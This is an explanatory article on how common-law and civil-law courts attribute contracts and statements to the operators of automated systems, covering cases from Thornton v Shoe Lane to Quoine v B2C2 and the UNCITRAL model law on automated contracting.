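# How courts have treated contracts formed and statements made by automated systems

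## How a contract can form through a machine

Companies have let computers deal with outsiders on their behalf for more than half a century. Insurers' systems issue policies, trading programs buy from and sell to each other within milliseconds, and chatbots answer customers' questions about fares and refunds. Some of that output is wrong, or is something no employee would have approved. A court then has to decide what the system's operator owes. The operator is the person or company that runs the system for its own purposes, even if someone else built it. It may have to honor the bargain its system made or pay for the harm a false statement caused, or it may owe nothing.

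Courts have mostly applied rules on contracts and false statements that predate computers. The most important decisions are *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), on an insurer's computer that reinstated a lapsed policy; the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), on cryptocurrency trades between algorithms; and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), on a chatbot's wrong answer about fares. To follow them, a reader first needs the answer to the older question of how a company can make a contract that nobody in the company knows about.

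### Offer, acceptance and the objective test

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. Courts in the common-law countries, such as England, the United States and Singapore, look for an offer and an acceptance. An offer is a proposal on definite terms, made by someone willing to be held to it if the other side agrees. Acceptance is that agreement. (Each side must also give or promise something in return, which is seldom in dispute when a machine is involved.)

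Nobody can directly observe what another person intends, so courts apply the objective test. Words and conduct mean what a reasonable recipient would take them to mean, whatever the sender intended. For example, a shopkeeper who signs an order for ten crates while thinking of one has generally ordered ten.

In Quoine, the Singapore Court of Appeal retold the English case on this point, Smith v Hughes (1871). A farmer gave a racehorse trainer's manager a sample of oats, and the trainer agreed to buy. The oats were new, but the trainer had wanted old ones and refused to complete the purchase. A jury sided with him, but the appeal judges ordered a new trial. The trainer's private belief that the oats were old was only his motive for buying, and it did not release him from the contract even if the farmer had noticed it and kept quiet. The outcome would have been different if the farmer had known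 that the trainer thought he was *promising* old oats.

A court that asks what a reasonable recipient would understand looks for conduct that appears to show consent, so it does not have to find anyone on the other side who knew about the particular deal. Setting up a machine to deal with the public unattended is conduct of that kind. The operator consents in general terms before the customer, the date and often the price are known.

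### A car park and an insurance system

The standard illustration of a contract formed through a machine is the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970, usually cited by the year of its law report, 1971). Francis Thornton drove to a multi-storey car park where a notice outside listed the charges and added "All cars parked at owner's risk". There was no attendant. As he reached the entrance, a light turned from red to green and a machine pushed out a ticket. Small print on the ticket referred to conditions displayed inside the building, one of which excluded the company's liability for injuries to customers. Three hours later, Thornton was severely injured in an accident while loading his car to leave. The trial judge found the company half to blame and awarded him a little over £3,637. The company appealed, relying on the conditions mentioned on the ticket.

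The timing of the contract mattered because the small print on the ticket could not change a contract that Thornton and the company had already made. In older cases about railways and cloakrooms, courts had treated the ticket as the offer, on the theory that a customer who disliked the terms could hand it back to the clerk. Lord Denning, the senior judge, thought this was a fiction even with a clerk, and that it could not work with a machine, because the customer might "protest to the machine, even swear at it", without any effect. In his view, the proprietor makes the offer before any ticket is issued, by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in the slot. Shoe Lane had no slot at the entrance (Thornton paid in an office on his return), so Denning treated the notice outside as the offer and the movement of the car, which changed the light,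 as the acceptance.

That passage has been cited more widely than its authority strictly allows. Lord Justice Megaw reserved his view on exactly when the contract was formed, and Sir Gordon Willmer also declined to address the question. All three judges agreed that the company had not done enough to draw so drastic a condition to Thornton's attention. None of them doubted that there was a contract, and the company's own defence depended on there being one, even though the company had no one at the entrance who could have known that Thornton had arrived.

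With a web shop, by contrast, the customer's order is usually the offer, which the shop then accepts. The Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts (United Nations, 2005) treats a proposal open to anyone online as an invitation to make offers, unless it clearly shows an intention to be bound. According to the explanatory note published with the treaty (United Nations, 2007), this protects sellers with limited stock, who would otherwise have to supply everyone who ordered. In theory, the shop can also catch an obvious pricing mistake before accepting an order, but nobody checks the price at that stage if a program sends the acceptance.

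In Software Solutions Partners, a 2007 English High Court case, no person had worked out the price of the contract. The company of that name supplied software through which brokers bought cover from insurers. When a broker typed in a customer's details, the software calculated quotes under criteria that the insurers had agreed with the company in advance, and it checked whether the risk was acceptable without referring the case to any insurer. Once the customer accepted a quote, the software produced the policy. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's summary, the High Court held that an insurer using the system had invited brokers, expressly or by implication, to make contracts through it, and had undertaken to stand by the resulting policies even while it was unaware of them. The insurer had made a standing offer, and the broker's acceptance took effect when the software company's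 system received it.

The policies were the insurers' own, even though the insurers had not built the software and another company maintained it. But the case is weak authority on what happens when such a system makes a mistake, because it was a tax dispute and no insurer was trying to get out of a policy. According to the report in the magazine Taxation, *R (on the application of Software Solutions Partners Ltd) v CRC* (2007), the customs authority had decided that the software company's services were not exempt from VAT, and the company challenged the decision. The Singapore judges in Quoine still relied on the case for the proposition that traders can be parties to a contract without knowing beforehand that it will exist or what its terms will be.

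### Persons, agents and tools

Even if no human being knew of the deal, the machine is not a party to it, because a party must have legal personality, the capacity to own property, owe debts, sue and be sued. Human beings have legal personality and legislation gives it to companies, but software does not have it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), the template for most American state law on electronic contracts, defines "person" to include individuals, corporations and "any other legal or commercial entity". It defines computer programs separately, as sets of instructions, and treats a transaction as something that happens between persons.

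If a court treated a pricing program as the seller of a car, the buyer would have a claim against something with no car to deliver and no money to pay damages. In practice, the court can either hold the operator to the deal or hold nobody to it.

A second possibility is that the machine acts as the operator's agent. In law, an agent is a person, such as a sales representative, whom someone else (the principal) authorises to act for them. Agents make their own decisions and can go beyond their instructions. When that happens, the agent may be personally liable, and the principal may not be bound by the deal unless the principal led the customer to think the agent had the authority. A tool, by contrast, has no authority to exceed, so whoever uses it is responsible for the result.

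Both American and international drafters treated software as a tool. The American Act uses the unfortunate phrase "electronic agent", but the commissioners explained in their comments that they meant a machine with "no independent volition of its own". The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which prepares treaties and model legislation on commerce, considered comparing software to a sales agent but rejected the comparison. In its explanatory note, the UNCITRAL secretariat specifically excluded the agency rules that limit a principal's liability for an agent's faulty behaviour, so an operator cannot argue that its program exceeded its authority.

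This can be hard on the operator, who may be an ordinary consumer. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer, gives the example of a shopper who asks an AI tool for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food. The tool orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. The shopper may well owe the vendor for all of it. The shopper can try to recover the money from the tool's developer, but the developer's terms of service probably disclaim responsibility.

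One objection to the tool theory is that it was developed with simpler programs in mind. The American commissioners assumed software that stays within preset instructions. They conceded that later programs might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to adapt. According to their comment on automated transactions, which Proskauer quotes, the intention behind a machine-made contract comes from "the programming and use of the machine". That works when one company both programs and uses the machine, but less well when a developer has programmed a shopping assistant to favour its own commercial partners and a customer with other interests uses it. In civil-law systems such as Germany's and China's, the doubt concerns the declaration of intent, an expression of will meant to have legal effect, because it may be unclear whose will an unpredictable output expresses.

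UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to a new model law on automated contracting still applies the tool theory to AI systems. It avoids the words "autonomous" and "decision" because readers might take them to imply that a system has a will. Keeping the tool theory is more a choice about who carries the risk than a finding about software. It is hard to see a better choice as long as software cannot own or pay anything.

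### What the legislation provides

Legislators have mostly just removed doubts about the law. Section 14 of the American Act, which appears in the Minnesota Statutes as *Automated Transactions*, contains three rules. The parties' electronic agents can form a contract between them "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one, for instance when the person does something that they are free to refuse to do and have reason to know will complete the deal. Thornton's drive up to the traffic light fits this description fairly well. Under the third rule, ordinary law determines the terms of the contract.

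According to Proskauer, 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted the Act, and New York has its own statute. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made through electronic agents, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". That condition covers a gap in section 14 of the Act, which provides that a contract *may* form but has no rule on whom it binds. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote in its prefatory note that machines' actions "will bind the user of the machine". It also insisted there that the Act is not a general contract statute, and it left the rules on attribution and mistake largely to other law.

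Article 12 of the United Nations convention is narrower still. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract "on the sole ground" that no human reviewed the system's individual actions or the resulting contract, but it may refuse on any other ground. The convention has been in force since March 2013, and 18 states were bound by it when UNCITRAL adopted the model law in 2024. It does not cover contracts for personal or household purposes or trades on a regulated exchange, so it excludes many of the disputes one would expect to see in court.

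Unlike the earlier texts, the model law has a rule on attribution, which means treating a machine's output as the act or statement of a particular person or company. Under article 7, an automated system's action is attributed according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If there is no such procedure, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify that person, UNCITRAL suggests considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known what the system was doing, and cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

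An optional article 8 softens this. The other side may not rely on an output if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the operator did not expect it. A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. Since that takes time, the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are running a joint project, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, to draft clauses that businesses can put into their contracts now.

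### Four questions, and two ways of counting the loss

UNCITRAL treats attribution as a separate question from what a party knew or intended and from whether it is liable. The court cases are easier to understand if the same distinctions are made. A dealer's chatbot might, for example, tell a customer that a used van on sale for £10,000 has a new engine when it still has the old one.

Attribution, the central issue in State Farm v. Bockhorst, is whether the statement counts as the dealer's own. The objective test determines what the statement means. A reasonable customer might hear a promise about the engine or only a description, and might take "new" to mean reconditioned. Even if the statement was a promise and the customer bought the van, the dealer may argue mistake. A serious error by one party can undo a contract if the other party knew of it or, in some legal systems, should have known.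 Quoine was largely about this rule. If there was no promise, the customer may still claim damages for negligent misrepresentation, as the passenger did in Moffatt. The customer must show that the dealer owed them a duty of care and made a false or misleading statement without reasonable care, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

The last two ways to claim money are easy to confuse because the customer complains of the same sentence in both. Suppose the van is worth £9,000 but would be worth £12,000 with a new engine. If the dealer *promised* a new engine, the court puts the customer where they would be if the dealer had kept the promise. They would have a £12,000 van instead of a £9,000 one, so the dealer owes £3,000. If the dealer only made a careless false statement, the court puts the customer where they would be if they had never heard it. They would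 still have the £10,000 they paid instead of a £9,000 van, so the dealer owes £1,000.

A customer can sometimes recover more by claiming for reliance than by enforcing the promise. If a van like this would fetch only £9,500 even with a new engine, the customer made a poor bargain, and would recover £500 on the promise but £1,000 for reliance. But a customer who would have paid the same price for the van anyway has lost nothing by relying on the chatbot, and can recover only on the promise.

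Someone who breaks a contractual promise is normally liable however careful they were, whereas negligent misrepresentation requires carelessness. A dealer that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would therefore have a possible defence to the £1,000 misrepresentation claim, but the testing would not help against the £3,000 contract claim.

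## When a company is held to its computer's output

A company may argue that its computer's output was not the company's own act. The American insurer State Farm made this argument after its computer revived a lapsed car policy. It lost in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), a Kansas case decided by the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

### A policy reinstated by computer

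Alfred Bockhorst bought the policy in December 1968 through State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame. He later stopped paying, and the policy lapsed on August 24, 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on Saturday, October 4, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed Dame a check for six months' premium, then went to see him and told him about the accident. Dame picked up the check at the post office at about 1 p.m. He warned Bockhorst that State Farm might not reinstate the policy, and sent the check to the regional office in Missouri. He did not tell the office about the accident or note what time he had received the payment.

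On Monday Dame reported the accident to State Farm's claims adjuster. The adjuster looked into it, doubted that Bockhorst was covered and phoned the claims superintendent, who shared those doubts and passed them on to the head of the division that processed premiums. Meanwhile, that division had received the check and entered it in the computer in the usual way. The computer had no data on the accident or the time of payment, so it reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, which was 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm mailed the notice on October 10. It did not tell Bockhorst until November 18 that his cover had begun at 1 p.m., about twelve hours after the accident. It refunded the premium and asked a court to declare that it owed nothing.

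The trial judge held that State Farm had waived its right to refuse cover, meaning that it had intentionally given up a right it knew it had. On appeal, State Farm argued first that the policy was void, or never had any legal effect, because Bockhorst already knew of the loss when he paid. The appeal judges agreed that a customer who hides a loss cannot insure against it, as in the Kansas case State Farm cited, where the customer had fraudulently concealed an injury. But Bockhorst had hidden nothing, and the trial judge had cleared everyone of fraud. An insurer that knows about a loss can still cover it, and courts in several other states had enforced such waivers.

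State Farm also argued that the notice was an unavoidable product of its computer, and that nobody who knew the facts had chosen to give anything up. According to trial testimony, the premium division heard about the accident only when the payment was already in the system and staff could no longer remove it.

The judges rejected State Farm's arguments about both knowledge and intention. The adjuster and the claims superintendent had known about the accident since October 6, four days before the notice went out. One hand of a company "must be charged with what the other hand knows and does", so it made no difference if the premium division found out late. The judges left open whether the knowledge of a local agent like Dame would have been enough on its own. The reinstatement was also avoidable. State Farm conceded that its staff would never have entered the payment if Dame had mentioned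 the accident, and that if he had noted the hour of payment, cover would have started then. Judge Murrah wrote that if "the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault", because the computer had followed the information and directions that people gave it.

The decision is narrower than that sentence, which taken alone suggests that every computer error binds the company. Bockhorst had been open about the accident, several employees knew of it before the computer issued the notice, and the company then waited more than a month to object. If the computer had sent the notice on Saturday afternoon, when only Dame knew, State Farm would have had a much better case.

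The reasoning on intention is the weakest part of the judgment. Murrah blamed the reinstatement on the "errors and oversights" of State Farm's employees, yet he also treated it as intentional, which an oversight normally is not. The result is easier to defend under the objective test, though the court did not put it in those terms. Bockhorst had told the insurer's agent everything, and the insurer then issued him cover that began just before the accident. He could fairly take that as a decision in his favor, though Dame's warning might have made him doubt it.

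### Reading an output as a person would

The objective test depends on a recipient who reads the message. When a customer fills in a web form and a program replies, there may be no one at the company who reads it. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, addressed this problem in *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (X ZR 37/12, 2012).

In September 2009 a man booked return flights from Dresden to Larnaca for two people on an airline's website. He did not yet know who would come with him, so he typed "noch unbekannt" ("not yet known") as both the second passenger's first name and surname. The form carried a notice that names had to match the passenger's identity document and could not be changed after booking. The airline's system confirmed the booking the same day, and the airline took €365.42 from his account. When he phoned to give the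 second name, the airline treated this as a forbidden name change and told him he could only cancel and book again. He flew alone, then sued for the price of the second ticket and for the compensation European law gives passengers who are denied boarding.

The courts in Dresden dismissed his claim. The second court, like the booking system, treated the words as the passenger's name because they were in the name fields. It reasoned that the airline had contracted to carry a person with that name.

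The Federal Court rejected this approach. The person or company that uses a computer system makes and receives the declarations, not the system itself. The meaning of a declaration therefore depends on how a human recipient could understand it in good faith and in line with common usage, not on how the system would probably interpret and process it.

The judges applied this test to both sides' messages. A human reader at the airline would have seen that "not yet known" was not a name and that the customer wanted to choose his companion later. The airline had to expect such entries because it had decided, to save money, not to install a check on names. The customer also had to read the airline's reply sensibly. An automated message can accept an offer if it states, without reservation, that the company will carry out the order. But this reply was addressed to "Mr. Noch unbekannt", and an earlier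 notice had expressly ruled out choosing a companion later, so the customer had no reason to think that the airline was making an exception for him.

The two messages matched word for word, but the parties had never agreed on who would fly, so there was no contract for the second seat. The airline had to refund €182.71, half of what it had taken. The customer got no compensation, because compensation required a confirmed booking.

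Although the confirmation was the airline's own statement, it did not give the customer the right he claimed. The test favors operators when an output is visibly mechanical, as this one was. When a system answers in fluent sentences, customers have fewer clues that the output is mechanical.

### Two disputed jackpots

The warning that helped the airline was on the booking form itself, but many companies put such provisions in long terms and conditions that few customers open. In two English gambling cases, courts considered whether such terms can override what a customer saw on screen. In both, a random number generator had already picked a modest prize when the player pressed the button, but a faulty animation then made it look as if the player had won £1 million or more.

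In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), the Court of Appeal ruled against a player, Joan Parker-Grennan. In August 2015 she had paid £5 to play a new online game run by Camelot, then the operator of the National Lottery. Players uncovered two sets of numbers, looking for a match between them. Two 15s flashed on her screen, and a message congratulated her on winning £10. She also noticed two 1s, which did not flash, and the prize for that number was £1 million. She took a screenshot and called Camelot before pressing the "Finish" button. The discrepancy came from a coding error in the animations that affected 0.24% of plays over 36 hours.

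Parker-Grennan relied on the short instruction on the game screen, which told players to match any winning number to any of their own. She argued that Camelot was responsible if faulty software had produced a second match. The judges looked at the fuller "Game Procedures", which players could open from a drop-down menu. Under these, matching numbers would turn white and flash, a message would show the amount, and the player then had to press "Finish". Each play could win only one prize. She had therefore won £10, and the screen showed the same amount after she pressed the button. Lady Justice Andrews thought any reasonable player should have realised this even without reading the procedures.

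Camelot could use these terms only if they were part of the contract. Parker-Grennan had clicked "I Accept" when Camelot updated its terms, and the judges held that a link or a drop-down menu can give customers enough opportunity to read them. Her lawyer wanted websites to make customers scroll through the terms first, but Andrews replied that this would only make people fed up. Under Andrews's ruling, a click might still not be enough if a site gives customers too little time or scatters its terms behind too many links. Traders must also do more to point out terms that are "onerous or unusual", but the judges found none among the terms Camelot needed.

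One of Camelot's clauses allowed it to cancel a play if the result on screen differed from the one its computer had fixed. Camelot did not need this clause, because its final message and its records both showed £10. Andrews left open whether Camelot could have relied on the clause if the final screen, including the flashing lights, had shown a win of £1 million.

A similar case came before a single High Court judge in *Durber v PPB Entertainment Limited* (2025). In October 2020, Corrine Durber was playing Wild Hatter on the Paddy Power website, which PPB ran. She got three jackpot symbols, which took her to a prize wheel. She clicked to spin it, and it stopped at the "Monster Jackpot" of £1,097,132.71. PPB paid her £20,265.14, the "Daily Jackpot" that its generator had selected. PPB's supplier had swapped the two prizes' labels while changing the animations on September 1. The fault affected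 14 plays over 48 days.

PPB relied on two clauses in the 45 pages of general terms. Under the first, the generator determined all outcomes, and PPB's records prevailed over what the customer's screen showed. Under the second, PPB was not liable for "systems or communications errors" and could cancel the affected plays.

Mr Justice Ritchie found that neither clause helped PPB. The first contradicted the separate rules of the game, which told players to spin the wheel "to determine which of the offered jackpot tiers will be won", and under PPB's terms the game rules prevailed in a conflict. The second did not apply because a person had mislabelled the prizes, and PPB's terms elsewhere listed "human errors" separately from system errors. He also found that both clauses were onerous and unusual, and that PPB had done too little to draw Durber's attention to them, so they had never become part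 of her contract. Even if they had, they would have been unfair under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. He gave judgment without a trial for Durber, who had claimed the difference between the two prizes, almost £1.08 million.

The two results are largely compatible because each court read the contract to find out what decided the prize. Both operators had ranked the rules of the particular game above their general terms. Camelot's game rules and the final message on the screen both supported the computer's result. At Paddy Power, the rules and the screen supported the larger prize, and only the generator and PPB's records showed the smaller one. An operator can therefore make its records prevail over the display, but it should do so plainly, in the rules that players are likely to read. Ritchie suggested that a rule requiring PPB to validate large jackpots would have avoided the problem.

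*Durber* carries less weight than *Parker-Grennan*, which three appeal judges decided unanimously, and parts of Ritchie's reasoning in *Durber* can be challenged. Like Murrah in *State Farm*, he reasoned that the software had done what people programmed it to do. That kept the company responsible in *State Farm*, while here it took the error outside the clause protecting the company. But people write all software, so if their mistakes do not count as systems errors, the clause covers little more than broken equipment, clashes between programs and power cuts. The game rules also included the words "Malfunction voids all play and plays". PPB raised them only after the hearing, so Ritchie heard no argument on them, though he doubted that anything had malfunctioned. An operator that relied on such words from the start might do better.

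### A letter without a decision

The strongest authority against holding an organisation to its computer's output is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax dispute in the Federal Court of Australia. Two of the three judges held that a computer-generated letter did not record a legal decision, because no official had reached one.

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The request went to an officer, Ian Celantano, who spoke to Pintarich by phone. As Pintarich remembered it, Celantano told him that if he could pay by February "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for that in writing, to show his bank. According to Celantano's note, however, he had asked Pintarich to pay the tax itself in full while the office considered the interest.

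Celantano then entered some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system produced and sent a letter that he never read. In it, the office agreed "to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43" by January 30, 2015, and called this a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later demanded about A$345,000 more in interest, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only part of the interest. Pintarich asked the courts to set that decision aside, arguing that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest when it sent the letter.

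All three appeal judges agreed with him that the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would settle everything. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington nevertheless ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much. The two judges accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but thought such a case was unlikely to arise very often.

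Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had authority to cancel the interest, the request was his to handle, and he had meant to send Pintarich a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it unread. That official could not later disown the letter by pointing to what he had been thinking. Kerr wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", and he doubted that the problem would stay rare, since agencies already used automated systems for decisions in bulk.

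Kerr has the better argument about the future, because a rule that requires a human conclusion cannot be met once an agency automates the whole process. But the majority's ruling stands, because the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, as the lawyer Campbell (2018) reported in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

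It is doubtful that the ruling carries over to contracts. Pintarich's case depended on a statute under which the tax commissioner could cancel this kind of interest only if satisfied of certain things, for instance that special circumstances made it fair. Both sides accepted that somebody had to have made a decision. A contract has no such requirement. The insurers in Software Solutions Partners had reached no conclusion about any individual customer, and the English court still treated the policies as theirs. Moshinsky and Derrington themselves allowed that their description of a decision might not suit every legal issue. (A court in Hangzhou, China, has since had to decide whether a promise made by an AI counted as its operator's declaration of intent.)

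At the hearing, the judges asked Pintarich's lawyer whether he wanted to argue that the letter was an offer, which Pintarich had accepted by paying. The alternative was estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it. Pintarich applied to add both arguments, but all three judges refused because the tax office would have run its case differently, and might have called more evidence, if he had raised them at the trial. The contract argument would also have faced the difficulty that Pintarich already owed the money he paid, so he arguably gave nothing in return. Kerr thought the new arguments "not without potential merit", but the court never ruled on them.

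## Mistakes in contracts made between trading algorithms

An operator that is responsible for its computer's output may still be able to undo the resulting contract for unilateral mistake, a serious error that the other party knew about or, in some circumstances, should have known about. A court therefore has to determine what the other party knew, which is difficult if that party was also using a program that nobody was monitoring.

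### Printers for S$66

The leading Singapore case on this rule is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005). Digilandmall was an online shop that sold a Hewlett-Packard laser printer for S$3,854. On January 8, 2003, an employee of a related company, who was working on a training template, accidentally changed the price to S$66. The shop noticed only on the morning of January 13, when a customer asked whether the price was right. By then 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. The shop refused to deliver, and six buyers sued. They knew each other and had together ordered about 1,600 printers in the early hours of January 13.

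Both sides accepted that the shop's automated confirmations had, on the face of it, formed contracts, but the judges held that the contracts were void because the buyers had known the price was wrong. A friend had told one buyer in an online chat that the price was probably a posting error. Others had looked up the printer's normal price before ordering. The objective test does not protect a buyer who knows the seller does not mean the stated price.

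This common law rule requires actual knowledge of the mistake. A court can infer actual knowledge from the circumstances, and it treats buyers who shut their eyes to an obvious mistake as knowing about it. Constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable person in the buyer's place would have known, does not make a contract void. The appeal judges disagreed with the trial judge on this point. Constructive knowledge matters only in equity, a separate body of rules that courts developed to soften the common law. In equity, the contract is voidable if the buyer had constructive knowledge and also behaved unconscionably, for example through sharp practice.

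The distinction matters to third parties. Nobody can acquire rights under a void contract, so someone who innocently bought one of these printers from the first buyer could lose it. A voidable contract stands until a court sets it aside, and the court can refuse to do so in order to protect an innocent purchaser.

At common law, the mistake must also concern a term of the contract. The Singapore Court of Appeal applied this requirement in Quoine. It cited Smith v Hughes, where a buyer's belief that the oats were old was only his motive for buying them.

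### How B2C2 sold at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market-maker, a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell so that others have someone to trade with. Its chief technical officer estimated that Quoine made about 98% of the market-making trades. Quoine made these trades with its Quoter Program, which set prices using data from other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange with its own program.

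On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed the login passwords for several critical systems but forgot to update them in the Quoter Program. The program could no longer get prices from outside, so it stopped placing new orders to exchange Ethereum (ETH) for Bitcoin (BTC). An alert should have reported the fault, but it was switched off. Over the next six days, other traders used up the existing orders, leaving very few open offers to buy or sell in the order book.

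Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ETH from Quoine to trade with. The exchange's software continually estimated the cost of closing their positions at the prices in the order book. On the night of April 19, with few offers left, the software calculated that their collateral no longer covered their loans. It automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ETH at the best available price, however high that was.

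B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders in the book. Its designer, B2C2's director Maxime Boonen, had realized that the program would stall if the book were ever empty, so he had given it a fallback price of 10 BTC per ETH for its sell orders. The going rate was about 0.04 BTC. With little left in the book, the program used the fallback price, and the forced orders took the cheaper offers first and then B2C2's.

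B2C2 sold about 309.25 ETH for about 3,092.5 BTC in 13 trades, at 9.99999 or 10 BTC per ETH. At the market rate of 0.04 BTC per ETH, that ETH was worth about 12.4 BTC, so B2C2 gained roughly 3,080 BTC. The two customers did not have that much. Pulsar had only about 13.5 BTC, but the software sold some 3,000 BTC on Pulsar's behalf because it did not check whether an account could pay for a forced trade.

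At 6:15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms said that a filled order was "irreversible". A risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that Quoine had not given users enough notice to make the statement part of their contracts. Quoine's remaining argument was that its two customers had made a mistake. The trades were between those customers and B2C2, so Quoine was not a party to them, but the judges assumed without deciding that it could use the argument.

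### What the programmer knew

B2C2 won at trial in the Singapore International Commercial Court in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). On appeal, four of the five judges agreed that Quoine had broken its contract, and Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon wrote for the majority.

The two customers had believed they would buy ETH at close to the market price. The trial judge treated this as a mistake about a term, the price. The majority disagreed, because the two programs had arrived at the price and both had worked as designed. In its view, the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail. Menon compared them to a buyer who overpays an innocent seller because a third party has lied to the buyer. The lie does not undo the sale, and the exchange's failure likewise did not undo these trades.

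This was enough to defeat the common-law argument. But the judges had left open whether equity might also cover a mistaken assumption, so they went on to consider what B2C2 had known. Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened. In writing about the trial judgment, two academics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had said that traders must not become immune from the law of mistake just by using a program. They also thought it unrealistic to search a programmer's mind for knowledge of a mistake that had not yet happened.

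The majority replied that the programmer had to foresee only the type of mistake, not the particular one. Both sides' algorithms were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output, so a court could trace an output back to its programmer and ask the reason for it. The judges also took into account what the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned after it was written, up to the moment the contract formed. Someone who discovers a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it is treated as knowing about it.

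The test is whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and was acting to take advantage of the mistake. Boonen did not meet either part. He first set a very high fallback price, then reduced it to 50 BTC and finally to 10. The trial judge accepted that he had mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a trade at that price unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. He had also not thought about customers trading with borrowed money. The majority pointed out that he wrote his email after the trades. He would also have been unlikely to react as he did if he had designed his program to exploit such a mistake.

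Quoine did win on one point. All five appeal judges rejected the trial judge's finding that it held the bitcoin on trust, as B2C2's property. Quoine's database recorded how much it owed each customer, but the coins it stored did not have to match those balances, so the arrangement was more like a bank account. B2C2 could still claim damages under its contract, with the amount to be decided at a later hearing. The trust point would matter much more if an exchange went bankrupt, because creditors generally cannot reach assets held on trust. Loke (2020), in *Mistakes in Algorithmic Trading of Cryptocurrencies*, reads the decision as a warning to customers not to assume that they own what the exchange holds for them.

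### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Lord Mance, agreed with most of this, including that there was no mistake at common law, but he would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades in equity. In his view, a contract should be voidable if a reasonable trader who knew what was happening could only have concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

Mance thought that the majority had left out the evidence that normally decides such cases. When two people negotiate, a court looks at market conditions to judge whether one of them must have noticed the other's error. The majority instead looked at what Boonen was thinking when he wrote the program, long before these trades. Boonen had said that the fallback price was for "unfathomable" events in the market, but no such event had occurred, and he could see this because B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges. His email the next morning showed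 that he had recognized a breakdown almost at once, and Mance found it curious that the trial judge had not mentioned the email.

Mance also addressed the requirement of unconscionable conduct. Boonen had done nothing wrong in designing the program, but it could be unconscionable to *keep* a benefit that one knows resulted from an error. Quoine had been careless, but mistakes usually involve some fault, and the same breakdown could have happened without any, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and traders had not agreed to accept whatever the machines did in such extreme circumstances.

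The majority responded that the parties had chosen to trade through programs without knowing whether a contract would form or on what terms. If a court imagined a human trader looking at the deal, it would give the parties a right to a final review that they had not bargained for.

This argument is convincing when a price is merely bad, because a company that switches on a trading program accepts the risk that it will overpay during a panic. It is less convincing when the program breaks down. People could nearly always agree in advance what should happen if one of them makes a mistake, and the law of mistake exists largely for those who did not. Digilandmall had also let a program confirm its sales without a final human check, and the court still released it from the S$66 price.

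The majority's test also has an awkward effect, which is that it can favour programmers who think less about why a trade might happen. Boonen had not thought much about why anyone would pay 250 times the market price. If he had concluded that only a malfunction could explain it, B2C2 would have been in a weaker position. The test covers what he should have known as well, which reduces this problem, but Quoine would still have had to show that he was acting to exploit the mistake. The word "only" makes the test even harder to meet, because one plausible innocent reason for a trade at the fallback price can protect the trader, even if that reason had nothing to do with the trade that took place.

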